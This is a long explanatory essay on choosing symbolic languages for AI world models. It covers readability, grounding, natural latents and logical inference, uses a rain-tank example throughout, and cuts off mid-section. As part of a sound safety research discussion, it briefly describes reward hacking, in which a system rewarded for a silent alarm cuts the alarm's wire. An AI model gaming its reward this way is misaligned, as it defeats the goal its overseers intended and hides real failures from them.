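# Choosing a symbolic language for AI world models: readability, logic, causality and interventions

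## What a symbolic world model is and why people want to read one

A world model is a representation used to predict how some part of the world behaves, including how it would respond to an action. Forecasters use one to predict tomorrow's weather, and a chess program uses one to work out which positions a move can lead to. The psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested in 1943 that people and animals carry a "small-scale model" of reality in their heads and try out alternatives on it before they act. As Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* recounts, early AI researchers took up the idea eagerly. SHRDLU, a program of the late 1960s, held a hand-written description of blocks on a table and could answer questions such as whether a pyramid can support a block. Nobody managed to extend such descriptions to more realistic settings, and by the late 1980s the roboticist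 Rodney Brooks had given up on them, arguing that "the world is its own best model". Neural networks revived the idea because they learn their models from data, so nobody has to write the rules.

The term has since spread to video generators, learned simulators and much else. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions. "Learned" is too narrow for anyone interested in the language of the model, since SHRDLU's programmers wrote theirs by hand and engineers still do. Zhu is surely right, though, that a model only needs to capture what its purpose requires. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) separates models for understanding, which expose the entities and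 mechanisms in a situation, from models for prediction, which people judge by the futures they generate. A model can predict very well without helping a person who looks inside it understand the situation.

A symbolic world model is meant to provide both. A person or machine writes it in a symbolic language, which is a notation with fixed rules for which expressions are allowed and what each one means. Equations, logical formulas, computer programs and causal diagrams with probabilities attached all qualify.

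### A tank, a pump and an alarm

One example is a tank that collects rainwater. It rains with probability 0.3. A controller runs a pump with probability 0.9 when it rains and 0.1 when it does not. In rain, the tank overflows with probability 0.2 if the pump runs and 0.8 if the pump does not. It never overflows without rain. An overflow triggers an alarm.

As a diagram, with an arrow from each cause to whatever it directly affects:

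```
Rain ───────────────► Overflow ─────► Alarm
  │                      ▲
  └─────► Pump ──────────┘
```

And as text:

```
rain       with probability 0.3
pump       with probability 0.9   if rain
pump       with probability 0.1   if not rain
overflow   with probability 0.2   if rain and pump
overflow   with probability 0.8   if rain and not pump
alarm                             if overflow
```

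The diagram shows at a glance the dependencies that a reader would have to piece together line by line from the text, but it omits all the numbers in the text.

The *syntax* of the language is the set of rules for which lines are allowed. "Overflow with probability 0.2 if rain and pump" is allowed, but the same words in a scrambled order are not. The *semantics* is the rule that gives each allowed line its meaning. It also determines what to conclude when no line covers a case, and none of the six lines covers the tank in dry weather. To conclude that the tank never overflows without rain, the reader needs the convention that anything no line makes true is false. Under a different convention, where a missing line means that nobody knows, the same six lines leave open whether the tank overflows in dry weather. Two competent readers could therefore get different models from the same text.

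*Inference* means deriving what follows from a model, by logic or by calculating probabilities. For example, we can infer from the text and the convention together that the alarm stays quiet in dry weather, although this isn't written in the text.

*Expressiveness* is the range of things a language can state. The notation above cannot express that the tank takes an hour to fill, that the water level is 2.3 metres, or that every tank on the site has the same design. One can add all of these, but doing so usually makes inference harder.

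*Readability* is how reliably a person can tell from the text what the model means and implies. It depends on the reader as much as on the text, so the way to measure it is to test readers. A reader who doesn't know the convention about missing lines will get the dry tank wrong, even though the six lines look easy, and may feel quite confident in the wrong answer.

### The same knowledge in weights

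One could also train a neural network on a few thousand records of rain, pump, overflow and alarm. The result would be a long list of numbers, the network's weights, which it would multiply and add to make a prediction. The list has a syntax and an exact semantics, but the semantics covers only the arithmetic. No rule connects a given number with the pump or the other things people have questions about.

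Capable AI systems probably do contain such hidden models. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent which performs well enough on a sufficiently diverse set of multi-step goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment. The proof includes a procedure for extracting that model by giving the agent various goals, observing its choices, and computing from them how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. The error is smaller for better agents. The original result covers deterministic agents in a finite environment that they can fully observe. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends it to agents that randomise, though the estimate recovered from these is poorer, and to agents that see only part of their environment.

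Quanta Magazine, however, describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between any two points in Manhattan without having a coherent street map. When researchers blocked 1% of the streets, its performance collapsed. On this account, today's language models have "bags of heuristics", disconnected rules of thumb that may contradict one another. This finding is compatible with the theorem, because the theorem concerns agents that succeed at a broad range of goals and the navigator had learned a single kind of task. But an outside observer can't tell from a network's everyday performance whether it has a good model, a patchwork of heuristics, or something in between. The extraction procedure doesn't give the observer much to read either, since it yields transition probabilities between states without explaining them.

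In autumn 2026, reading a network's weights directly began to look less implausible. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave frontier language models the raw weights of small game-playing networks. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 named the game in 12 of 12 trials, but fell to chance when the researchers shuffled the weights. The team then trained networks on three new games. Astra recovered where things are on the board but mostly missed what matters for a world model, which is how the game works, including what each action does.

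One kind of network was fully legible. Astra had written a network for the game Breakout directly, by devising a strategy and encoding it in weights, only about 4% of which were non-zero. Two models independently translated the network into Python, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states that Goworek and colleagues tested. The models could recover a program because the weights had been written to encode one, which ordinary training doesn't guarantee.

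Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, also found that the difficulty lay in meaning. Ahmed gave Opus 5.5 every weight of small image classifiers, about 125,000 numbers each. Its local arithmetic was good, but its interpretations came largely from famous datasets. It mistook a network that sorts satellite images with 99.57% accuracy for a classifier of animal photographs, and gave the name "frog" to an output that a tree-detecting feature favoured. When Ahmed reordered the outputs of a network trained on a standard set of vehicles and animals, Opus 5.5 still found the two groups but put the wrong name on every pair of classes it interpreted. These were mostly single runs, and neither team studied networks built as world models. Interpretability researchers who can run a network and record its internal activity also have far more to go on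 than a list of weights. Still, the results suggest that a reader can recover some structure from weights but is most tempted to make up the names of things.

### What people want to read it for

The most obvious reason to read a world model is to check a system's beliefs before trusting its plans. Suppose an AI system schedules the pump, and its model puts the chance of overflow at 0.02 instead of 0.2 when it rains and the pump is running. An engineer who has the site's records and can read the model will catch the error. If the number is spread across a network, the engineer may not find the error until the yard floods.

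A second use is stating what the system must not do. A requirement such as "keep the chance of overflow below 5%" assumes that "overflow" refers to something in the system's model. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* (Ruthenis, 2023) bases a strategy for AI alignment on this point. People's values concern abstract things far from any sensor, but the signals that are easy to train an AI on are close to the sensors. Alignment researchers use the name "pointers problem" for the difficulty of getting from these signals to what people value. In the pump example, a system rewarded for a silent alarm can get its reward by cutting the alarm's wire. If its designers can find the overflow variable in its model and write the goal in terms of that variable, cutting the wire gains the system nothing.

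Ruthenis argues that it would be enough to have tools that make an AI's world model readable, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. Developers could retrain the AI to aim at the right variable. They could also keep only the world model and either train a new decision-maker on top of it or write a search procedure over it by hand. If none of that worked, they could still study the model for what it contains. The argument that such tools are feasible rests on two claims. The first is the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that the structure of the world leads different minds to converge on certain concepts. The second is an engineering claim that because many parts of an AI need access to the world model, its contents should settle into a consistent format, and anyone who works out that format can read all of them.

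The evidence in the essay supports a weaker claim than its title suggests. Researchers had edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model answered accordingly when asked about the tower, but did not mention the tower when talking about Rome. A unified store of facts should not behave like that. Ruthenis thinks that such a store partly exists already, unnoticed, and will partly appear only in more capable systems. Both may be true, but the second is a forecast, and a plan that depends on it can't be carried out until the system it is supposed to make safe exists.

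The essay also distinguishes a repository of concepts from an engine that simulates scenarios with them, although people tend to use "world model" for both. The distinction matters for a third use, asking what an action would do. The six lines about the pump are a repository. A person or program still has to work through them to find out what happens if the pump stays off tonight. Someone who can read the lines therefore also needs to be able to tell whether the engine handles them properly.

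Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) combine all three uses in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how the AI system affects the outside world. A safety specification describes, also mathematically, which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof, which others can audit, that the system meets the specification relative to the world model. The last few words carry a lot. A proof about the pump model covers the tank in the model, and it covers the tank in the yard only as far as the model is right. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore rank kinds of world model by how much safety each could support:

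- Level 0: no explicit world model, only what training data and feedback imply.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator, which people can run but not read.
- Level 2: a trained generator of probabilistic causal models, which people can test on the models it proposes.
- Level 3: one or more probabilistic causal models that human experts have audited in full.
- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of physical law.
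- Level 5: no particular model, because the guarantee holds in every possible world.

Up to level 3, the ranking mostly reflects how far people can audit the model. The pump example would reach level 3 if the site's engineers had reviewed and agreed with it. Levels 4 and 5 seem far off for a model of an electricity grid or an epidemic, so in practice a guarantee would depend on experts reading formal text and spotting its errors.

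Dalrymple took the framework to Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explains that in November 2025 the programme stopped investing in specialised AI systems, because general ones were acquiring the necessary skills anyway, and put its effort into mathematical tools for assurance and auditing. In *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann asks for a common foundation in which many modelling languages can coexist. Ammann also expects trust to depend mainly on specifications and assumptions, which are the parts humans would have to read.

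Others want readable models on a much larger scale. Ruthenis's *Research Agenda* (2025) seeks a world model "written in some symbolic language" that would be about as hard to understand as a vast codebase plus a new physics textbook. Yoshua Bengio's proposed Scientist AI, described in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), would generate causal theories as logical statements and estimate the probability of answers to questions, without having goals of its own. The statements may be in a formal language or in ordinary prose. The choice matters because prose has no fixed semantics, so two readers who interpret the same sentence differently may have no rule for settling who is right.

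### Three questions for a checker

Whoever checks a symbolic world model, at whatever scale, has three things to find out.

*What does this statement mean?* "Overflow" might mean that water is coming over the rim or that a float switch has closed. If the same switch triggers the alarm, the last line of the pump model is true by construction and is no evidence about the water. The model may also leave unclear whether a pump with power but a blocked inlet counts as running, or whether 0.3 is the chance of rain in an hour or in a day. Even when the syntax is valid and the semantics are exact, the author and the reader can take the terms to refer to different things in the world.

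*What follows from it?* The six lines imply a specific probability of overflow, and a specific probability that the pump was running given that the alarm has just sounded. Few people could see either number just by reading the lines, though they could work both out with a pencil. With sixty thousand lines they would need a computer, and they would also need to know whether it derived everything, approximated, or stopped before finishing.

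*What would happen if we intervened?* The controller mostly runs the pump in rain, so someone who sees it running learns something about the weather. An operator who switches it on by hand does not. The site's log could well show more overflows when the pump is running than when it is idle, even though pumping prevents overflows. Someone who mistook that correlation for an effect of the pump would turn it off. To predict what switching the pump by hand would do, one has to disconnect the pump from the weather in the model and leave the rest unchanged. This is valid only if the arrows in the diagram represent causes, which drawing them as arrows does not guarantee.

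## What ties a symbol to the thing it names

We could give each variable in the six lines about the tank a meaningless name: G1 for the rain, G2 for the pump, G3 for the overflow and G4 for the alarm.

```
G1   with probability 0.3
G2   with probability 0.9   if G1
G2   with probability 0.1   if not G1
G3   with probability 0.2   if G1 and G2
G3   with probability 0.8   if G1 and not G2
G4                          if G3
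```

A computer would treat this exactly like the original. A patient reader can still work out that G3 never happens without G1, that G2 makes G3 less likely when G1 happens, and that G4 has a probability of 0.3 × (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8), or 0.078. But nothing in the text refers to water any more. The same lines could describe a hospital ward where G1 is a virus reaching a patient, G2 is a drug nurses give to most infected patients and a few healthy ones, G3 is a fever and G4 is a red mark on the chart.

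The new version lacks *grounding*, the link between a symbol and the thing in the world it is supposed to stand for. In the yard, a wire from a rain gauge could provide it. Anyone who can pour water into the gauge and watch which symbol switches on can soon recover G1's name. Someone who has only the text can rule out some meanings (G1 isn't sunrise, which happens every day), and could rule out more in a larger model, where G1 would have to fit hundreds of other lines. But that reader can only compare patterns of relations, so they can't tell the tank from the ward, which has the same pattern.

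### Labels that promise too much

The relabelling test dates back to McDermott (1976), who complained in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity* that AI programmers were fooling themselves with the names they gave to parts of their programs. A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what the program was meant to demonstrate. McDermott's advice, which *wishful mnemonics* (2023) quotes by way of the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell, was to call the loop G0034 and see whether the programmer could still convince anybody that it understood something. Ireson-Paine, who summarised the paper in 2009, notes that McDermott admitted to making such mistakes too.

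*Truly Part of You* discusses another of McDermott's examples, a program that records that happiness is a state of mind by linking a node called HAPPINESS to a node called STATE-OF-MIND. If the second node is renamed, the program contains IS-A(HAPPINESS, G1073), which is much less impressive. If every node is renamed, nobody can tell whether the program is about happiness or hamburgers, because deleted names "don't grow back". The essay also proposes a stricter test, whether the system could regenerate the knowledge after losing it. A program that only stores the line "seven plus six is thirteen" can't recover it after deletion, but a program that can add doesn't need to store it. Similarly, a pump controller with a rain gauge and a long log could probably rediscover a variable that behaves like G1, whatever its designers called it, but a controller with six typed lines and no gauge could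 not.

Statisticians have had the same trouble with variables that a program finds in data. In factor analysis, a program looks for a few hidden quantities, called factors, that would account for the correlations in a table of data, such as people's test scores. The investigator then names them. *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010) quotes Brian Everitt's 1984 complaint that investigators name their factors and then imply that these have a reality beyond the data. On this view, "verbal ability" is shorthand for the fact that scores on certain tests are correlated. Everitt did allow scientists to treat a factor as standing for a theoretical construct, but they then have to supply the theory themselves.

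### Whether symbolic models are easier to read at all

McDermott was criticising programs that people wrote by hand. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, Wentworth (2022) used the same test to argue against the general idea that symbolic models are more readable than neural networks.

1. Small causal diagrams look very readable. Wentworth's specimen is in the style of Judea Pearl, who developed much of the theory of such diagrams: the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery.
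2. A person supplied the labels, and the labels do most of the work. The mathematics ignores them. The same code could model how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how these affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
3. To interpret a model is to find out what its internal parts correspond to in the world. Researchers who find a neuron that responds reliably to trees have interpreted that neuron.
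4. A label doesn't settle the correspondence. Someone who wants to know whether a node called "tree" really tracks trees has to do the same work as for an anonymous neuron.
5. A system that learns its own variables supplies no labels, and nobody is going to write a billion of them afterwards.
6. So logic, probability and causal models are no more interpretable than neural networks.

Wentworth even thinks it may be lucky that neural networks are now ahead, because their lack of labels at least accurately reflects how little anyone knows about what their parts mean.

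The argument depends mainly on the third premise. The conclusion is hard to avoid if interpretation consists entirely of matching parts to things, but people who check a world model also want to know what follows from it and what an action would do. For these purposes, G1 to G4 are nearly as good as English. A person can derive the probability of G4 by hand from the scrambled lines and say which line each factor came from. A network trained on the same records would also give the prediction, but a person could not trace it through the weights in this way.

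One commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that readability depends on size. If a neural network needs 5,000 unlabelled numbers for a job and a probabilistic program needs five, the program is easier to read. If they need a quadrillion and a trillion, both are unreadable and it hardly matters which is worse. The commenter suggested a more modest title, to the effect that logical and probabilistic systems can be giant inscrutable messes too, which is the claim the argument actually supports.

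A researcher in probabilistic programming objected that large, readable symbolic models already exist. The Unity game engine models the physical world, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz models how diseases spread between populations. Such a system can be far more readable than a neural network that does a similar job, even if no one person understands all of it. These examples are good evidence that readable models can be large, but they don't address the premise about learned variables, because people built these simulators and named things as they went. The same researcher added that programs that learn by searching over other programs have mostly kept a readable structure too, because their designers choose meaningful building blocks. A critic answered that a generator of handwritten characters is a long way from a model that has to cover the colour of tyres,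 the etiquette of wearing white after Labor Day and when to try the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality in a proof.

Another commenter thought the problem came from learning. Even a neural network is readable if engineers choose the meaning of each neuron in advance and set the weights to match. The Breakout network that GPT-6 Astra wrote directly into weights is an example.

The most damaging reply is that knowing a model's structure is valuable even when its variables have no names. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out Bayesian inference, the updating of probabilities on evidence, over an enormous web of variables, they would call it a breakthrough even with every variable still unnamed, because they would know what kind of step each part of the calculation is. Anyone who builds the web directly has this knowledge from the start. The response in the thread was a partial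 concession: the argument is decent, but without the inference procedure the web is a circuit, much as a neural network is.

The premise that a learned model comes without labels holds less well than it did in 2022, because a language model now names every variable as it writes a program. This brings McDermott's complaint back in a new form. A name records, at best, what the writer took the variable to be, and somebody still has to check whether the variable behaves that way. Opus 5.5, for example, mislabelled an output of a satellite-image classifier as "frog".

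### Why a fixed format does not fix the meaning

One remedy is to decide what the symbols mean before learning starts. Designers define a format in which every slot stands for something they understand, and a search procedure then fills the slots.

Engineers who want to find the diamonds in an AI system's world model could write a simulator of quantum chemistry in which the world's state is a list of particles that changes by fixed rules. A search procedure then looks for a starting state and a set of "bridging laws", which derive the system's observations from the simulated particles, and keeps a combination that reproduces the recorded observations. Because the engineers wrote the simulator, they know what each entry in the state means, so they can find the diamonds by looking for carbon atoms in the right lattice.

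Even with the absurd amount of computing power this would take, the plan fails. Simulated matter, like real matter, can form a computer, so some of the possible starting states contain a computer that runs a quite different program for predicting the observations. The bridging laws then only need to read that program's output. Such a state can easily score better than a faithful one, because the program can model distant things coarsely and near things finely, and it can include gravity, which the chemistry simulator leaves out. There are probably also far more ways to misuse the simulator than to use it as intended. When the engineers inspect the winning state, they find circuitry. Every entry still has the meaning the format defines, such as a carbon atom at a particular place, but the world has no carbon atom there. If anything in the model represents diamonds, it is a pattern in the simulated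 computer's memory, in a code that nobody has seen before.

The search returns whatever scores best on the observations, and the score doesn't measure whether a symbol keeps its intended meaning. The same effect appears on a small scale in ordinary training. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber, who designed a neural network with special memory cells in 1997, warned that early in training the network tends to "abuse" those cells for other jobs, such as supplying a constant. A restrictive enough format can prevent this. A convolutional network, a common design for recognising images, applies the same detector across the whole picture, and training can't change that because the format can't express anything else. But a format that restrictive would struggle to describe the world at large.

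*Modular induction* is an attempt to get meaningful parts out of the search itself, by favouring short descriptions. Someone who has the concept of an oak can store what oaks have in common once and then note only how each tree differs. As it stood in December 2025, the proposal covered only a frozen world in which nothing changes, and even there it ran into trouble. Let P be the prototype of a concept and I₁, I₂ and so on its instances. K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x, and K(x | y) is the length of the shortest program that prints x when it gets y as input. A concept then costs

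```
K(P)  +  [K(I₁ | P) + c₁]  +  [K(I₂ | P) + c₂]  +  …
```

where each c covers extra details, such as where the instance is. Now look for the cheapest set of concepts that reproduces the world exactly. One might hope for oaks, rivers and tanks. The actual winner is a single concept whose prototype is the entire world and whose only instance is also the entire world:

```
K(world)  +  K(world | world)  +  c   ≈   K(world)
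```

The middle term is close to zero, because a program that gets the world as input only has to print it. Splitting the world into separate concepts can hardly improve on this, since one big program is the best way to share code between the parts.

The natural fix of capping each concept's complexity and letting larger concepts call smaller ones can fail. If the cap leaves room for an interpreter, which is a program that runs other programs, the simplest solution is to make the interpreter a concept and feed it the description of everything else as input. Lowering the cap may not help, because several small concepts that call one another can together form an interpreter. Capping the inputs as well would make it impossible to describe things that really are complicated. The proposal offered no solution to this problem, and its search for concepts that people would recognise remains unfinished.

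### Measuring length in a language people know

In *Research Agenda*, Ruthenis also relies on compression but is much more hopeful about it. The agenda starts from the idea that people understand complicated things in pieces. They explain a body by its organs, organs by tissues and tissues by cells, and each step is simple enough to hold in working memory once they understand the earlier ones. Ruthenis takes this to reflect the structure of the universe. The shortest exact description of the world should then have the same layers, because anything that several parts share would appear only once, one level up. So a powerful enough compression procedure, applied to enough varied data, ought to produce a well-organised world model. To make the result readable, Ruthenis would measure its length in a language that people already know, such as Python.

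Python may be a poor language for describing the universe, in which case the shortest description would begin by defining a better one. Measuring total length is supposed to keep that new language readable. The definitions count towards the total, so the shortest way to introduce a new term should be through short steps from terms that are already available. A neural network would make a long definition, because every weight adds to the length. A reader could pick any part of the model, trace its definitions back to plain Python, and then work forward again, learning the vocabulary on the way. Ruthenis requires only the output to be symbolic, and doesn't propose to search for the model by tinkering with symbolic structures, which is how earlier symbolic learning failed.

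On this view it does no harm if the shortest description of the world is one big program, provided that the program is orderly inside. Short programs often aren't. Programmers who compete to solve a problem in the fewest characters call the sport code-golfing, and the results are notoriously hard to read. Here is the pump model in a single line of Python, where R() gives a random number between 0 and 1:

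```
r=R()<.3;p=R()<.1+.8*r;a=R()<r*(.8-.6*p)
```

The line generates rain, pump and alarm with exactly the right probabilities, but 0.6 is the difference the pump makes to the chance of overflow in rain, not the probability of anything in the yard. It appears because a subtraction is shorter than a second case. The line also has no variable for overflow. In the model the alarm sounds exactly when the tank overflows, so a separate variable would add length and predict nothing new. The difference between alarm and overflow matters when a system can silence the alarm by cutting its wire. If the records included some broken wires, the model would need an overflow variable, so the data have to contain the distinctions people care about. Ruthenis expects code-golfing to be a nuisance that practical adjustments can reduce. That seems plausible for the odd arithmetic, but no improvement in coding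 style would restore the missing variable.

Ruthenis also appeals to the standard result that a program in one general-purpose programming language can run in any other with the addition of an interpreter, whose length is fixed however long the program is. Insisting on a readable language should therefore add only a constant to a model's length. But running everything through an interpreter also takes time at every step, and it doesn't make the program easier to read. If the shortest description in Python is never more than a constant longer than the one in the best alien language, it may well be an interpreter for the alien language followed by a model written in it, which is how modular induction failed. Ruthenis answers that the alien language would have a definition in simple steps. Perhaps it would, but the definition of a language is a small part of understanding what someone has written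 in it. In Conway's Game of Life, for example, the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The rules fit in a few lines of Python, yet people have built objects in the game whose behaviour nobody would guess from the rules.

A commenter cited a theorem Shane Legg proved in 2006, which implies that more powerful predictors must be more complex. Ruthenis replied that something complex in this sense can still be well organized. Wikipedia is far too complex to hold in one's head, and people use it by looking up the page they need. This answers the objection, but Wikipedia's readers already know what most of the words refer to.

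In the agenda, Ruthenis treats attaching terms to data as a separate problem called "truesight". The front page of an online newsletter, for example, covers different topics on different days, so no fixed rule can connect that part of the data to one part of the world. Finding the right attachment requires a new search each time through the concepts the model already contains. When the agenda appeared in 2025, Ruthenis had not yet formalised this step.

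Ruthenis calls human world models "autosymbolic", meaning that the mind containing one can read it as a structure of symbols. If so, they are evidence that a readable world model is possible. A critic objected that people can't read most of what they competently know. Native speakers follow a grammar that few of them can state, and good scientists have a taste in research problems that they can't fully explain. Ruthenis answered that every concept a person can call to mind and reason with, such as cats and trees, is an example of readable knowledge, as is all of science and technology. The critic replied that science is a joint effort, so it can only accumulate steps that people can explain to one another. Ruthenis concedes that people can't break most of their concepts down into basic operations, and would accept an external model that people could understand as well as their own.

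The relabelling test also casts doubt on what human concepts show about readability. People can read their own concept of a cat because it is connected to their eyes, their memories and the cat. Those connections would be lost if the same structure were printed for somebody else with the names removed. Human concepts are therefore decent evidence that the world has a compact conceptual structure, but weak evidence that an outsider could read one.

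### When two modellers can translate

Part of Ruthenis's optimism comes from research on when one mind's concepts must have counterparts in another's. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) considers two modellers, Alice and Bob, who make identical predictions about two observable things but explain those things, X₁ and X₂, with different hidden variables, or latents. Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, so that anyone who knows the value of his can work out hers. She doesn't know which latent Bob uses, only that it fully explains the connection between X₁ and X₂.

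She has this guarantee exactly when her latent meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: given the value of the latent, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- *Redundancy*: X₁ alone determines the latent, and so does X₂ alone.

Wentworth and Lorell call such a variable a natural latent. Their standard example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium, where X₁ and X₂ are two well-separated lumps of the gas. Measuring either lump reveals the temperature, and once the temperature is known, the detailed state of one lump gives no further information about the other. Both statements are very close approximations.

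The proof starts from redundancy, which means that Alice's latent equals some function of X₁ and also some function of X₂. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent because his latent mediates between them, so the two functions are independent too. But the two functions always agree, and independent quantities that always agree must be constant. So each value of Bob's latent goes with a single value of Alice's. Redundancy can't be replaced by a weaker condition, because Bob could use X₁ or X₂ itself as his latent, since either trivially mediates. Alice's guarantee has to cover both choices, so her latent must be a function of each.

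In the pump example, rain is not a natural latent over the pump and the overflow. The uncertainty about rain is 0.88 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss, and 0.43 bits remain after seeing whether the pump is running. Mediation also fails, because the pump still affects the overflow when it rains. Rain would come much closer to being a natural latent over two rain gauges at opposite ends of the yard. The overflow and the alarm do have an exact natural latent, but only because they never differ. Their common value meets both conditions, but the theorem does not determine whether to call it "overflow" or "alarm".

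A little noise can break an exact condition. *Two Classical Answers to "What do Two Variables Share?"* (2026) gives an example in which two observers see the same random bit, each with some private noise. If a fresh coin toss replaces one observer's bit just 1% of the time, the information that both can extract with certainty drops from one bit to zero, although they still share 0.955 bits statistically. Wentworth and Lorell therefore proved their theorems for approximate conditions too. In their worked example, someone tosses a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000. The side that comes up more often in the first batch nearly always does so in the second, with an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits, so the coin's bias determines the more common side to within about 0.12 bits.

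*Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026) calculates how much information is lost to the approximation. Alice and Bob now watch the same room through cameras in opposite corners. For any concept, the part Alice can't get from her feed plus the part Bob can't get from his equals the information the concept carries beyond what the feeds share, plus any agreement between the feeds that it leaves unexplained. When each view is a single quantity and the two follow a joint bell curve, even the best concept that explains all the agreement contains some information that each observer can't get from their own view. This shortfall rises towards half a bit per observer as the views become more alike, and disappears only when they are identical. A person and an AI system never have identical views of the world, so some shortfall is normal.

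The assumption that Alice and Bob make the same predictions is more worrying. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) gives a counterexample with a communication channel that carries a million bits. Alice is all but certain that the output copies the input, and Bob is all but certain that the output is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of about 1 in 2⁵⁰. Their distributions are only about 50 bits apart by a standard measure, yet Alice's natural latent carries a million bits and Bob's is empty. Some readers thought latents should behave this way, since a short scientific paper can also overturn the concepts its readers use. As a partial remedy, the post constructs the latents in a particular way that limits the mismatch, but the limit loosens as the number of variables grows. This makes it harder to translate between a person and an AI system, because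 tests can only show that their predictions nearly agree.

The theory leaves other questions open. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that whenever an approximate natural latent with some randomness exists, a deterministic one does too, which would have made the results much simpler. In the post that accompanies *Natural Latents*, they report a fatal flaw in the proof. They offered a $500 bounty on the question, and by July 2026 there was an answer only for bell-curve distributions. Even where every condition holds, the theorem establishes only that a translation exists. As Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge, the two parties still have to work out which words go with which latents.

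Wentworth's *The Language of Bird* is a piece of fiction in which this work is done, though he doesn't present it as a likely future. A speaker at a programming conference in 2028 describes Bird, a language whose library contains accurate formal translations of human concepts. A programmer who imports "Bookshelf" gets the concept together with its links to books, rooms and, eventually, sensors. A machine told in Bird to put a strawberry on a plate does so, but it might also kill someone in the process, because Bird captures what the phrase means and none of the social context that people take for granted.

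A commenter suspected that such concepts would have to be fuzzy, with objects ranging from definitely a bookshelf to definitely not one. A contract in Bird would then specify that, given certain documents and camera footage in a certain order, Bird must assign more than 99% to the statement that one party tried in good faith to put the strawberry on the plate. The reply accepted this. Such a concept is formal in that anyone who runs it on the same data gets the same answer, but the same is true of a trained image classifier. So in a well-grounded pump model, the word "overflow" might depend on millions of weights. Engineers could read the rules about overflow, but they would have to test the word itself on real tanks.

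## Logical inference: what follows from the model, and at what cost

Many faults in a world model appear only when several lines are combined, so someone reading it line by line can miss them. A program that derives the model's consequences can find them.

Suppose one line of the pump model makes the alarm sound whenever the tank overflows, and another keeps the alarm silent at night. Each line looks harmless, but together they imply that the tank never overflows at night, so adding a midnight overflow from the site's log makes the model contradictory. In ordinary logic, a contradiction implies every statement. For example, if the alarm sounds, then "the alarm sounds or the yard is dry" is true, and if the alarm also doesn't sound, the yard must be dry. A safety proof that rests on such a model is worthless because anyone could prove the opposite from the same model.

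In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Large First-Order Knowledge Bases*, Schulz, Sutcliffe and colleagues (2017) describe a tool that looks for contradictions in large collections of axioms, the statements a model takes as given. A theorem prover, a program that searches for proofs, usually runs out of time on a whole collection, so the tool gives it smaller groups of axioms that concern the same few symbols. If the search finds nothing, there may still be a contradiction among axioms that the tool never tried together. Even a consistent model may not be the right one. Researchers have translated parts of SUMO and Cyc, two large stores of general knowledge, into simpler logics so that provers could check them. Benzmüller and Ziener (2013) warn in *Automated Consistency Checking of Expressive Ontologies* that a consistent translation may no longer mean what the original meant.

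Other faults cause no contradiction but lead to absurd conclusions. In one version of SNOMED CT, a medical vocabulary with formal definitions, every amputation of a finger counted as an amputation of an arm, though nobody had written that. The vocabulary used one concept for a whole body part and a broader one for "this part or any piece of it". A finger is a piece of an arm, so if an author defines amputation of an arm with the broader concept, the definition also covers amputation of a finger.

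In *Pinpointing in the Description Logic EL*, Baader, Peñaloza and Suntisrivaraporn wanted a program to trace the erroneous conclusion back to its premises, because the axioms responsible were among more than 350,000 others. Axiom pinpointing computes the smallest sets of axioms from which a given conclusion follows. For a similar error about hands, six axioms were responsible, few enough for a person to read.

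### Sound, complete and decidable

A conclusion *follows from* a model if it is true in every situation in which all the model's statements are true. An inference procedure is *sound* if everything it derives follows from the model, and *complete* if it can derive everything that follows. An unsound procedure might derive that the yard can't flood when the model allows a flood, and an incomplete one might miss a flood that the model implies.

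The question of what follows in a language is *decidable* if some procedure always stops with the correct answer, yes or no. Decidability is a property of the question, so a particular program can still fail to answer a decidable question. Suppose an engineer asks whether the model implies a flood, and the program finds no proof. This shows that the model doesn't imply a flood only if the program is complete and finished its search. Otherwise the engineer has learned very little, because a proof may still exist.

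### No rain, so no alarm?

Without its probabilities, the core of the pump model comes down to two rules:

```
overflow   if rain and not pump
alarm      if overflow
```

It isn't raining. Does it follow that the alarm stays silent?

If we first read the rules as plain implications, the overflow rule guarantees an overflow when it rains with the pump off, but doesn't determine whether the tank overflows in any other case. In dry weather there are eight combinations of pump, overflow and alarm, and the rules exclude only the two in which the tank overflows and the alarm doesn't sound. The alarm sounds in four of the remaining six, perhaps because somebody left a hose running into the tank or pressed the test button. The rules therefore don't determine whether the alarm sounds in dry weather.

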